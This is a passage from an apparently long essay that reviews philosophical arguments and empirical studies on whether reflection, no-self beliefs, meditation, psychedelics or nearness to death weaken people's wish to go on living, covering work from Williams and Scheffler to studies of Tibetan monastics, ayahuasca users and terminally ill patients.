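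Nagel is less reassuring in *The View from Nowhere*. Tallis quotes his remark that a person's vanishing from the world is no more remarkable or important than his highly accidental appearance in it. Nagel also writes that the objective standpoint cannot accommodate the full subjective value of death. But this is a limitation of the objective standpoint, and someone who noticed it would have some reason not to let that standpoint settle how much she cares about dying.

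Bernard Williams was more hostile to impartial morality. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976) he argued that people have ground projects, the commitments from which their categorical desires come. If impartial morality requires a man to abandon his ground project, it takes away what gave him an interest in being in the world. Williams thought no one could reasonably demand this. But he did not claim that such projects are selfish, and he allowed that a man might die for one. So Williams gives the woman a reason to resist an impartial demand, but not always a reason to be the one who survives, since someone else might carry out her project just as well. Reflection might also change her projects.

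Scheffler tried to fit personal concern into a mainly impartial theory. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) he proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which permits people to give their own interests up to *M* times the weight of other people's. In the simplest case, the woman may keep her forty years as long as the stranger would gain no more than 40 × *M* years. If *M* is 10, she may keep them unless he would gain more than 400 years. If *M* is 50, the limit is 2,000 years, and she was already entitled to keep them before she began to reflect. Scheffler did not say what the figure should be. Shelly Kagan objected that a multiplier alone would let people do harm as well as decline to help. The woman could take the stranger's drug as well as keep her own, so the prerogative needs a separate rule against harming people.

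A prerogative would also only permit the woman to favor her own life, so it cannot show whether she would want to live after reflection. Scheffler justifies it on the grounds that people naturally care about their own projects far more than those projects matter from an impersonal standpoint. This reason would no longer apply to someone whose feelings had become as impartial as her principles.

Susan Wolf doubted that such a person would be admirable. "Moral Saints" (1982) describes people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Some are happy because they care only about others' happiness, while others give up their own interests out of duty. Neither kind has much time to play the oboe, read Victorian novels or improve a backhand, and Wolf found their lives strangely barren. She argued that people can also judge a life by how good it is to be that sort of person, and that moral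 goodness is only part of this. She did not conclude that morality should be less demanding. If the woman's reflection covered everything she admires, she might well decide against becoming a saint. The saint who cares only about others' happiness most closely resembles the idealised self in the prediction, and Wolf evidently thought about this kind of saint for a long time without wanting to become one.

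A more recent objection concerns whether people can really value what impartial morality tells them to value. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, imagines a Zen teacher called Leah who praises a clarity of mind that she has never felt and finds sitting and breathing tedious. He argues that her life is inauthentic because she acts for the sake of something she doesn't genuinely appreciate. He also argues that people's lives gain more meaning from the good they do when it reflects their own character. A mother who raises her daughter with care can find more meaning in the daughter's happiness than the sperm donor can, even if he knew how well things would turn out.

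Riedener uses these ideas to argue that people may care less about those who will live in the very distant future. He accepts that present-day people can make very heavy demands on one another, so his argument doesn't protect the woman from a stranger who needs forty-one years. It is more useful against replaceability. If she stepped aside for a new person because the total view required it, and still badly wanted to live, she would be rather like Leah. But if reflection had changed her feelings as well as her opinions, she would no longer be acting against her feelings. Riedener also assumes that how much friendship, achievement and other goods improve a life doesn't depend entirely on the person's attitude to them, so anyone who believes that idealised preferences determine a person's good can't adopt his argument unchanged.

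### Does humanity's future matter more?

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler suggests that people may already be less attached to their own survival than they suppose. By "the afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal span but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler conjectures that many ordinary activities would lose their point, including some that people expect to benefit from in their own lifetimes. By contrast, people don't treat it as an emergency that everyone now alive will be dead before very long. He infers that the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

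In *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, Hiller (2023) argues that this inference is fallacious, because people in James's story lose future generations when they already know that they will die. He compares them to a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Losing the apples is a nuisance, but if she then loses the oranges too, she dies. That doesn't show that oranges are worth more to her than apples, since she could have lived on either.

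Hiller also invents figures for how much people might value three worlds: 11,000 if both the present generation and humanity go on indefinitely, 10,000 if only humanity does, and 100 if neither does. Losing the present generation lowers the value by 1,000, and losing humanity as well lowers it by another 9,900. The figures leave out a world in which only the present generation goes on. If people valued that world at 10,500, they would rather go on living themselves than have successors, and the other three figures would not need to change. Hiller suspects that many would make this choice, but he admits that he is guessing and that the question is for social scientists. Economists find that people heavily discount the interests of future generations, while psychologists find that many older people care a good deal about what comes after them.

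Even if Scheffler's conjecture is true, it has little to do with dying at forty. He compares humanity's future with the wish to live on indefinitely. People don't treat failing to live for a thousand years as a disaster, but they do treat losing forty expected years as one. Hiller points out that nearly every death leaves somebody grieving. He adds that future people seem replaceable in a way that people now alive are not, since nobody yet knows or loves them as particular individuals. The woman's sister, for example, knows and loves her in this way.

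### Who becomes impartial?

Sidgwick, Hare, Nagel, Williams and Wolf all thought about morality for much of their working lives. Only Hare ended with a fully impartial theory, and he believed people should mostly live by simpler principles that let them favour their own families. The other four allowed some special concern for one's own life, though for different reasons.

The conclusions Hare, Williams and Sidgwick reached depended a good deal on where they started. Hare assumed that a moral judgement is about what should happen, considered from everybody's position, and impartiality follows almost immediately from that assumption. Williams started with a particular man and what makes him want to go on living, and concluded that morality could require too much of him. Sidgwick started with both the individual's good and the universal good, and could not give up either.

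None of these philosophers thought that a stranger's agony counts for nothing, and few people could defend weighing their own interests fifty times as heavily as a stranger's once they had seen the ratio written down. Reflection probably lowers the ratio. But people would need a particular moral theory to lower it to one, and another to conclude that creating a new person is as good as keeping an existing one alive. Moral philosophers are a poor sample, since those who become utilitarians may have been unusually impartial to begin with. It would be more informative to ask ordinary people with different beliefs how much of their own lives they would give up for a stranger, and psychologists have tried a version of this with Tibetan monastics and others.

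## Do beliefs and information change attitudes to death?

Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, asked 1,181 people to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. A single dose of medicine would give them six more months. If they turned it down, it would go to a stranger with the same disease, whom they would never meet. Each person made ten choices, with the stranger's potential gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years.

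Someone with no concern for their own survival would presumably give the dose away even if the stranger gained only a month. People who kept it every time valued each month of their own life more than ten months of the stranger's. About 26 per cent of American Christians kept it every time, as did 31 per cent of nonreligious Americans and 34 per cent of Hindus from around Varanasi, compared with 72 per cent of Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns living in India.

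The researchers had predicted the opposite, because Tibetan Buddhism teaches that accepting the no-self view makes people less afraid of death and more generous. If that is true, the monastics should have been the most willing to give up their six months.

### What the monastics said about themselves

The monastics professed the doctrine that no self stays the same over time. Nichols and colleagues asked 60 monastics, 200 lay Tibetans, 99 Bhutanese Buddhists, 60 Hindus and 101 Americans how much their personality, beliefs, ambitions and other important characteristics would stay the same over a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). The same people then rated two statements saying that a core self stays exactly the same over time. A partly different group of 519 people ticked the reasons they relied on from a list of ten reasons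 not to fear death. One reason was that no self stays the same over time anyway.

| Group | Connection with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Rely on the no-self view to face death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
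| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

Thirty senior monastic scholars also answered some of the questions as they thought a good Buddhist should. Their answers about the core self averaged 1.53, which was not significantly different from the monastics' own answers.

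Some of these answers are hard to read as honest forecasts. When the monastics, who were still in training, rated their connection with themselves in five years, every one answered zero. Yet a novice of twenty presumably expects to still be a Buddhist at twenty-five and to like some of the same food. The monastics may have been giving the answer their teachers would want, in which case the questionnaire measured which doctrine they accepted rather than how they thought about their own futures from day to day.

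### What they feared

Nichols and colleagues measured death anxiety with the Fear of Personal Death scale, which Florian and Kravetz published in 1983. It has 31 statements about why dying in a year's time would be frightening, grouped under six headings: lost self-fulfilment, lost social identity, consequences for family and friends, transcendental consequences, self-annihilation, and punishment in the hereafter. The sample was larger this time, with 300 monastics, 300 Hindus, 200 lay Tibetans, 99 Bhutanese and about 650 Americans whose answers the researchers analysed.

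The monastics' unusual result was on self-annihilation, which the scale measures with four statements about the body's decomposition, everlasting sleep, the destruction of the self and the destruction of personality. The monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. The scholars thought a good Buddhist should score 2.23.

Across all six headings, the monastics' overall fear of death did not differ significantly from that of any other surveyed group except the Hindus. Some press accounts missed this, including Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death*, which reported that the monastics scored higher overall. The mistake is understandable, because Nichols and colleagues write in their abstract that the monastics showed greater fear of death than any other group, and do not mention that this was true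 only of fear of self-annihilation.

A total score on this scale is a poor guide to whether someone wants to go on living. According to Allmond, writing for Lifeway Research, Christians' greatest fears were for their family and friends and for their own self-fulfilment. If the woman of forty stopped minding her death for her own sake but still worried about how her sister would manage, she could score high on the family statements. Someone could also score low on every statement while calmly wanting to live another forty years. The self-annihilation statements come closer to measuring concern for one's own survival, but they also measure fear rather than the desire to live.

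The medicine task is closer still, since participants had to say what they would give up for more life. But it was hypothetical and only compared a person's own life with a stranger's. A monk might keep the dose to finish his religious training, or because he expects to do more good than the stranger would. In either case, his concern for his own survival would be largely instrumental. Nichols and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that monastics think they are more likely than a random person to contribute to the world. They also consider whether the monastics were more honest than everyone else, but see no good reason to think that three other groups were all less truthful.

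### Why didn't the doctrine help?

Nichols and colleagues think the monastics believed the doctrine without absorbing it. When people remember a first kiss, they feel that it happened to them, however much they have changed since, and they have a similar feeling when they imagine next year. The researchers suggest that this sense of being the same person within one life survives years of religious instruction. They illustrate it with the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones in the ruins of the family home. He seems to remember the grief as his own, rather than as part of a collection of earlier mental events.

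They add a second step to explain why the monastics were more afraid than other people. Instruction may have weakened the monastics' belief that the same self passes from one life to the next, a belief that memory does not support. Death would then seem to end the only self they still felt they had, whereas Christians and Hindus could expect their souls to survive.

The first step is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the nonreligious Americans' answers. Most of them presumably expect no other life, and they remember their first kisses as vividly as anyone. If the explanation were right, they would have been about as frightened as the monastics, but they averaged 3.33. The monastics also reported no less belief in an afterlife than the other religious groups did. Perhaps people who study impermanence every day think more often about their own destruction, but nobody has tested this.

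Buddhist philosophers think reflection can remove a belief in the self that comes from philosophy or religion, but that only prolonged meditation can dislodge an innate grasping at the self. This could explain why an argument might not change someone's attitude to death. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, although Big Think reports that they meditated daily. The study therefore provides little evidence about what decades of meditation would do.

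It also compared groups that differ in much besides their view of the self. Lay Tibetans mostly rejected a core self and had the lowest average fear of self-annihilation in the study, but their fear was not significantly lower than that of the Hindus and Christians, who believe in a persisting soul. Older Hindus and Americans feared self-annihilation less than younger ones, but there was no reliable age difference among the Buddhists. None of these comparisons shows whether a particular person's fear would change if she changed her mind about the self.

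There seems to be no published replication. Garfield and colleagues' earlier paper is by the same four researchers, so it is not an independent check. The researchers doubt that their result was a fluke, because they recruited at two distant monasteries and the fear scale and the medicine task gave results in the same direction. It is still a single study of one Buddhist tradition. It counts against the idea that professing the no-self view is enough to stop people minding death, but it is weaker evidence about people who have worked through the arguments and been convinced.

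### Expecting to change

Researchers can experimentally change what people believe about their future selves and test the effects. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) approached 141 American students a week or two before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, while the rest read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. All then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a card worth up to twice as much in a year, knowing that one of them would win a card they had chosen.

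Students who had read that graduation would make them very different people wanted an average of $67 extra to wait a year for a card, compared with $51 for the others. Parfit's argument about fading connectedness suggests a difference in this direction, but the students still cared about their future selves. On average, they would wait a year for a card worth $187 rather than take $120 immediately. Anyone who cared nothing about who they would be in a year would have taken the $120.

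In a second experiment, Bartels and Urminsky let some participants put off choosing the shop until the card became usable. Having this option made people more patient, but those who expected to change were less patient than the others whether or not they had it. This suggests that the students' choices weren't only due to being unsure what they would want by then.

In a third experiment, students judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, without being given any information about change. Thinking of ten seemed harder, and the students who considered ten rated themselves as less connected to their future selves. They would also wait about 1.8 months less than those who considered two to buy a laptop whose price would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over the year.

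In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) tested whether people who expect to change become more generous. They gave 140 Columbia University students a chance to win $6, which the students could keep or share with the charity Save the Children. If the money was due in a year, students who had read that people change gave more to the charity than students who had read that people stay the same. If it was due in a week, what they had read made no significant difference, presumably because people expect to change very little in a week. Among students dividing money due in a year, those who were less patient in other choices about money tended to give more away, as one would expect if they cared less about their future selves.

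In a pilot for their last study, people on average rated themselves about 20 points more connected to the person closest to them, excluding partners and children, than to themselves in thirty years. In the study itself, 68 people divided $155 between a friend now and themselves at a later date. They tended to give the friend more in the pairings where they felt more connected to the friend than to their future selves.

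Taken at face value, these results support a modest version of Parfit's view. People care less about a future self who seems less like them, and other people benefit slightly as a result. But the experiments measure how people divide money on the assumption that they will be alive to spend it. Wanting a gift card next year is what Williams calls a conditional desire, one that depends on being alive, so people who want the card less do not necessarily want to live any less. The passages also took only a few minutes to read, and their effect might well have worn off by the following week.

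The findings may not be entirely secure either. FORRT's database entry *To Know and to Care* records a failed attempt in 2026 to replicate a related 2015 finding by Bartels and Urminsky, that connectedness affects how people respond when they think about what else their money could buy. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports attempts to repeat two studies in which people wrote to their future selves, and the results cast doubt on whether the letters made people's decisions less delinquent or risky. Neither project repeated the experiments with gift cards and charity. Urminsky and Bartels have since acknowledged that the number of shared characteristics is not always the best predictor of whether people think someone is still the same person.

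These experiments conflict less than they seem to with the study of the monastics, who reported by far the least connection with their future selves and were the least willing to give up the medicine. A student who has just read that graduation will transform her may briefly feel that it will, whereas a novice may repeat for years that he has no lasting self without feeling that this is true. Giving away part of a $6 prize is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving away six months of life.

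### What do philosophers want?

Professional philosophers are relevant here because many of them have spent years with arguments about death and personal identity. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked them whether they would choose immortality, as part of a survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). Of the 1,113 who answered, about 45 per cent said yes or leaned that way, 41 per cent said no or leaned that way, and 14 per cent gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*).

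The many philosophers who answered yes, that they would choose to live forever, have evidently not become indifferent to living. The no answers are less informative, because a philosopher who would refuse may agree with Williams that an endless life would become tedious and still be horrified to learn that she has a month left. So the survey does not show that any philosophers are indifferent to living.

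The survey also offers some evidence on how far the wish to live depends on belief in a deep self. Only 15 per cent of those who answered a question about personal identity favoured the further-fact view, on which identity involves something beyond physical and psychological continuity. About 44 per cent favoured a psychological view and 19 per cent a biological one. Believers in a further fact are therefore too few to account for all the philosophers who would choose immortality. However, nearly a third of respondents gave some other answer about identity and may have held various views.

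Thirty-five per cent of the philosophers thought that a teletransporter traveller rebuilt out of new matter would survive, and 40 per cent thought the traveller would die. When asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 27 per cent called it survival and 54 per cent death. These figures are weaker evidence about concern for survival than they might seem, because the philosophers were choosing between the words "survival" and "death". Parfit thought that this choice mattered much less than whether relation R continued, so someone who agreed with him could answer "death" and still be willing to use the teletransporter.

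Philosophers are better stand-ins for reflective people than students in a ten-minute experiment, but they aren't ideal. Many of those who answered work on logic or the history of philosophy and may have given little thought to their own deaths. The survey also didn't record their views before they studied philosophy. The 45 per cent result would suggest that reflection weakens the wish for immortality if 60 per cent of them had wanted it at eighteen, but that reflection strengthens the wish if 30 per cent had.

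### Long lives, good and bad

The survey's question about immortality did not mention health. Someone who pictures an endless old age has a good reason to refuse, however much she wants to live. Donner and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem by asking people how long they would like to live, with and without a promise of lasting health. A woman who would like to reach 85 in ordinary circumstances and 150 if promised lasting health wants to live just as much in both cases. The promise only changes what she expects the extra years to be like. If we saw only her first answer, we could easily conclude that she does not much mind dying after 85.

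Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports an informal online survey about whether people would want more life on bad terms. The 1,090 respondents were mostly followers of the blog. One question had them choose between dying painlessly at once and working sixteen hours a day as a McDonald's cashier until they could no longer do the job. Another had them choose between ten more happy years and a mostly unhappy life until age 120. The instructions told them to consider only themselves.

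People disagreed sharply. Those who preferred death to the cashier's job were somewhat more likely to prefer the short, happy life as well, but the correlations between most of the questions were weak. The readers' comments suggest that this may be partly because answers depended on how people imagined the details. One reader would accept the long life if she were unhappy 60 per cent of the time but not 95 per cent. Another at first wanted to die rather than take the job, then thought about the music, the regular customers and the ride to work, and changed his mind.

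He had imagined his options in more detail, much as Sidgwick's account of a person's good requires, and his wish to live grew stronger. Others who imagined the sixteen-hour days in as much detail might have found that their wish to live weakened. The survey measured whether people judged a particular sort of life worth continuing, and its respondents were hardly typical. But the survey gives a reason to distrust quick answers in either direction, because even a little more thought can reverse them.

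### Reminding people about the future

The clearest evidence that a short prompt can change a judgement about mass death comes from Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. A large majority of participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. If deaths are all that matters, the difference between the first and second is greater. People who choose the other difference think extinction is uniquely bad, for reasons such as the loss of every future generation.

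In a British sample, only 23 per cent of those who gave the expected ranking judged extinction to be uniquely bad, while most gave more weight to the deaths. Other participants read versions of the question that directed their attention away from the victims or towards the long-term future.

| Version of the question | Judged extinction uniquely bad: British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no reminder | 23% | 19% |
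| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Catastrophe kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder made the unsurprising point, in a few sentences, that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. Even so, it roughly doubled the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually neglect the long-term consequences, so their unprompted answers may not be their considered views. The sterility version is less reliable evidence, because its effect in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance.

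This is evidence about people's concern for humanity's survival, not their own. The answers also do not show that people who come to care more about future generations care less about those now alive, including themselves, which might have supported the prediction indirectly. Suppose the woman of forty counts the loss as 80 if 80 per cent of people die and as 100 if everyone does, a difference of 20. If she is reminded of future generations and counts their absence as a further 70, the difference rises to 90 and she will now judge extinction to be uniquely bad, even though she counts the deaths of people now living exactly as much as before.

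Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In both samples, people who scored higher were somewhat more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people to that view, but call for more research. The test is a weak substitute for long moral reflection, because someone can do well on it without having thought seriously about ethics.

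A final group of 71 people, many of them readers of an effective altruism newsletter, had thought a good deal about the subject and named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Without any reminder, 86 per cent of those who gave the expected ranking judged extinction to be uniquely bad. They may have reached that view by reflecting, or they may have taken up the cause because they already held it. Either way, someone can spend her career trying to prevent human extinction and still very much want to go on living herself.

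## Do meditation, psychedelics or nearness to death weaken the wish to live?

Readers of an effective altruism newsletter have mostly reflected by reading and arguing. Some people try to change how they feel about death more directly, by meditating for decades or taking a drug that seems to dissolve the self for a few hours. Others have to face death because they are old or ill. If Buddhist philosophers are right that only long meditation can dislodge the innate sense of self, experienced meditators should be less afraid of death than the Tibetan monastics were.

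### Experienced meditators

Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, tested 38 meditators with a task that asks no questions about death. The participant lies in a scanner that picks up the brain's magnetic fields. A word that is either about death or merely unpleasant appears on a screen and stays there. Beneath it, the participant sees either their own face or a stranger's three to six times, for a quarter of a second each time, and then a half-and-half blend of the two faces. To keep people attentive, the researchers have them press a button whenever a face wears sunglasses.

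When a repeated image suddenly changes, the brain normally produces an extra burst of activity called a mismatch response, which in this task comes about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the blended face. In 2019 the same laboratory had tested 24 people with no special training. Their brains responded to the change when the face was a stranger's, whichever word appeared with it, and when their own face appeared under an unpleasant word unrelated to death. The researchers could not detect a response when people saw their own face under a word about death. They call this difference a marker of denial, an automatic assumption that death happens to others and not to oneself.

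The meditators' brains responded to their own faces when these were shown with words about death. The researchers had predicted this in a preregistration, and they interpret it as acceptance of death. The response was associated with higher self-reported well-being. Meditators who showed more acceptance also had more pleasant experiences of the self dissolving during meditation. When the laboratory later compared the meditators with 50 users of the psychedelic ayahuasca, the meditators' response was larger by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.99), so the true difference could be slight or large.

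Measurements of the brain's magnetic field are only indirect evidence of a person's attitudes. MindBlog (2026) criticises earlier meditation research for a similar leap, which was to treat a change in twelve people's brain rhythms as evidence that their model of the self had dissolved. A missing mismatch response might mean that the brain treats one's own death as impossible, or that the pairing is upsetting enough to disrupt face processing.

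The marker can also disappear without meditation. The laboratory's report to its funder, *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*, describes 50 people who had never meditated and whose defences against death collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers attribute the collapse to prolonged terror. If both terrified and serene people can lose the marker, its absence does not show that someone is at peace with dying, let alone that they wouldn't mind dying.

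### Ayahuasca users

Ayahuasca comes from the Amazon and contains the psychedelic drug DMT. Its Quechua name means something like "vine of death", and users often have visions of dying. *Embracing change* (David, Berkovich-Ohana and Dor-Ziderman, 2025) compared 54 people in Israel who had taken ayahuasca about 56 times on average with 53 people of similar age, gender and education who had never taken a psychedelic.

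| Measure | Ayahuasca veterans | Non-users | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death anxiety (1–5) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Avoiding reminders of death (1–5) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.82 |
| Acceptance of death (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.81 |
| Share of 31 reasons for fearing death that they endorsed | about 10% | about 40% | 1.20 |
| Acceptance of impermanence (1–7) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| Belief that death is annihilation (1–5) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.33 |

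David and colleagues then tested whether personality, mindfulness, beliefs about an afterlife, awareness of impermanence or acceptance of impermanence could explain the veterans' calm. Only acceptance of impermanence did. It statistically accounted for all of the difference in death anxiety and for 30 to 49 per cent of the differences in fear, avoidance and acceptance of death. Veterans who reported stronger experiences of losing their sense of self accepted impermanence somewhat more, but the number of ceremonies they had attended made no detectable difference.

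Accepting impermanence may simply be a broader form of accepting death, and not its cause. One statement on the impermanence questionnaire is "The idea that nothing in life lasts forever frightens me". Someone who agrees with it will probably fear death as well, since their own life is one of the things that won't last. David and colleagues also questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell which attitude came first or whether ayahuasca produced either.

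*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) used the face task to test 50 long-term users. The researchers expected them to resemble the meditators, but the marker of denial was intact. The users' brains responded clearly to a stranger's face under a death word (d = 0.57) and to their own face under an unpleasant word (d = 0.46). Their response to their own face under a death word was statistically indistinguishable from zero (d = 0.19). Yet the users said they feared death much less than the untrained group, and somewhat less than the meditators.

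Dor-Ziderman and colleagues rule out some explanations. The marker cannot be fixed for life, because the meditators lacked it. The veterans had dramatically lost their sense of self, rating their strongest such experience at 83 out of 100 on average, and were about as confident as the meditators that consciousness continues after death. The researchers suggest that lasting change requires the attention training that meditation provides, and say that others should test this.

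A theory of idealised preference should probably give more weight to what the veterans said than to what their brains did within a third of a second, because their answers at least express attitudes they can examine. The marker did not correlate with how much they said they feared death. Veterans with a stronger marker were, if anything, more satisfied with their lives, although this correlation is not significant after correction for the number of tests. Someone whose brain automatically separates death from herself might put off writing a will, but nobody has shown that she would give up more than other people for another year of life.

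### Sufis and the wedding night

Contemplating death is a central practice in Sufism, the mystical tradition within Islam. Sufis compare death to a wedding night, when the soul is united with God. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* (Puvia, Simione and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 Iranian Sufis, who had practised for almost 16 years on average, with 31 Iranians who did not meditate. Both groups wrote about their own deaths. Afterwards the Sufis reported less anxiety, although the combined test of anxiety and mood fell just short of statistical significance. They also completed more word fragments with words about death, an average of 0.75 out of six compared with 0.33. Puvia and colleagues take this to mean that the Sufis were not suppressing thoughts of death.

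Before and after writing, participants judged whether unfamiliar Chinese characters looked pleasant. A word such as "share" or "keep" flashed on the screen just before each character, because people tend to transfer their feelings about the word to the character. At first, the Sufis judged characters pleasant about four percentage points more often after sharing words than after keeping words. After thinking about death, they favoured the characters that came after keeping words, by about one point. The non-meditators shifted slightly towards the sharing words. Puvia and colleagues had allowed in advance for either no change or a shift towards the self, though the Sufis' result is surprising if contemplating death makes people selfless.

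No one in the study wrote about a neutral subject for comparison, so the researchers cannot be sure that thinking about death caused any of these changes. Sufis with more years of practice were less anxious, but age could explain this, since people who have practised for 39 years are probably older than people who have practised for one. In any case, a Sufi who longs for death as her wedding night still cares what happens to her, because she expects to go on existing with God.

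### Who takes up these practices?

People choose to meditate or to drink ayahuasca, and those who have bad experiences tend to stop. People who are already calm about death may be more willing to spend a night having visions of it. David and colleagues acknowledge that some people become more afraid of death after a psychedelic experience. Such people are unlikely to go on to attend fifty ceremonies. The two ayahuasca papers also come from one laboratory, which recruited through social media and personal contacts and compared brain data from experienced users with data it had collected earlier from other groups. *Exploring fears of death and dying using network analysis* (Calkin, Singh and Medvedev, 2025), a survey of 486 people, also linked meditation and psychedelics to lower death anxiety, but too few respondents had tried either for the researchers to be confident in the link.

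Random assignment removes part of this problem. In *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*, Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to different practices. According to David and colleagues, six weeks of mindfulness meditation and six weeks of a matched Christian practice reduced the fear of death and dying about equally, and both courses included exercises on impermanence. This is better evidence that practice can reduce fear than any comparison of experienced practitioners with beginners, but it doesn't show whether the volunteers became less keen to live.

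Practitioners' beliefs about death make their calm harder to interpret. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators for *Advanced Meditators' Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*. The most common view, held by 40 per cent, was that consciousness outlasts the body, which many inferred from their own experiences in meditation. Only about 7 per cent expected consciousness to end, compared with 23 per cent of the general population, according to the paper. The ayahuasca veterans differed from non-users more in seeing death as a passage than on any other measure in the table above.

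David and colleagues found that this belief did not account for the veterans' lower fear. But it still affects what they are calm about. A man who is emigrating may leave his house without being very upset because he expects to live in another one. To learn whether he minds being homeless, we would have to tell him there is no other house. Likewise, someone who calmly expects to outlive her body has not yet considered ceasing to exist altogether, which is the prospect the prediction is about.

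Only about 29 per cent of the long-term meditators Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed saw death as a natural process to accept without fear or attachment. They come closest to the idealised self in the prediction, but people can accept death and still hope to live longer.

### Psilocybin and cancer

In 2016 two American teams published trials of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, with cancer patients who were anxious or depressed. Griffiths and colleagues, in *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, gave 51 patients a high dose in one session and a very low dose in another, in random order. Depression and anxiety fell much more after the high dose, and the patients became more accepting of death. Ross and colleagues, in *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment*, gave 29 patients either psilocybin or niacin, a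 vitamin that makes the skin flush, and then the other drug seven weeks later. Their depression and anxiety also improved, but Dor-Ziderman and colleagues point out that this trial found no effect on death anxiety.

Most patients can tell whether they have taken a strong psychedelic, so expectation may account for some of the benefit. Because every patient eventually took psilocybin, the teams had no untreated group for comparison six months later. A Cochrane review by Schipper and colleagues (2024) found only six small randomised trials of psychedelic-assisted therapy for people with life-threatening illnesses. It concluded that psilocybin and LSD may reduce anxiety and depression, but rated the evidence as weak. Headlines have made the benefits sound more certain. The philosopher Chris Letheby remarks that someone reading them might think psychedelics reduce fear of death as reliably as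 aspirin reduces headaches. David and colleagues cite a count of 25 more registered trials, none of them with ayahuasca.

Even if the more hopeful findings are right, the patients did not become indifferent to living. In Griffiths's trial they reported that their lives had more meaning and that they were more optimistic. In 2021 Ross and colleagues went back to the 11 patients in their own trial who had reported suicidal thoughts at the start. Those thoughts had weakened within hours of the psilocybin session and stayed weaker for months. This is a very small group, but their greater peace of mind seems to have come with a stronger wish to live.

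### Close to death

Palliative care patients are one group in whom nearness to death might weaken the wish to live. In *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, Chochinov and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. It usually changed by less than ten points between ratings, but each patient's largest change averaged about 33 points within twelve hours and 68 within a month. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being influenced the will to live most.

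If a patient's rating of her wish to live falls from 80 in the morning to 45 in the evening, the cause may be trouble breathing, and she probably has not changed her view of the value of her life. Such ratings seem to measure how bearable the day is. To learn her considered wishes, someone would have to treat the breathlessness first and ask her more than once.

Aging brings people nearer to death gradually. Russac and colleagues (2007), in *Death Anxiety Across the Adult Years*, found that death anxiety was highest among people in their twenties and lower among older people, though women showed a second peak in their fifties. Because the study compared different generations, it cannot show that any individual became less anxious with age. Even if people do become less anxious about death, their wish to live may not weaken.

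Tsevat and colleagues (1998), in *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older*, asked 414 patients how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. On average, they valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health. About 41 per cent would not give up any time. Relatives who answered on their behalf tended to assume that they would give up more. The question resembles the choice about medicine that Nichols and colleagues gave the monastics, except that nobody else stood to gain the time. Many of these patients presumably wanted the months for the sake of a spouse or grandchildren, so their answers do not separate final from instrumental concern. Still, they show that people aged 80 or older who are ill enough to be in hospital can be very unwilling to give up a month of life.

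### Calm, indifferent or depressed?

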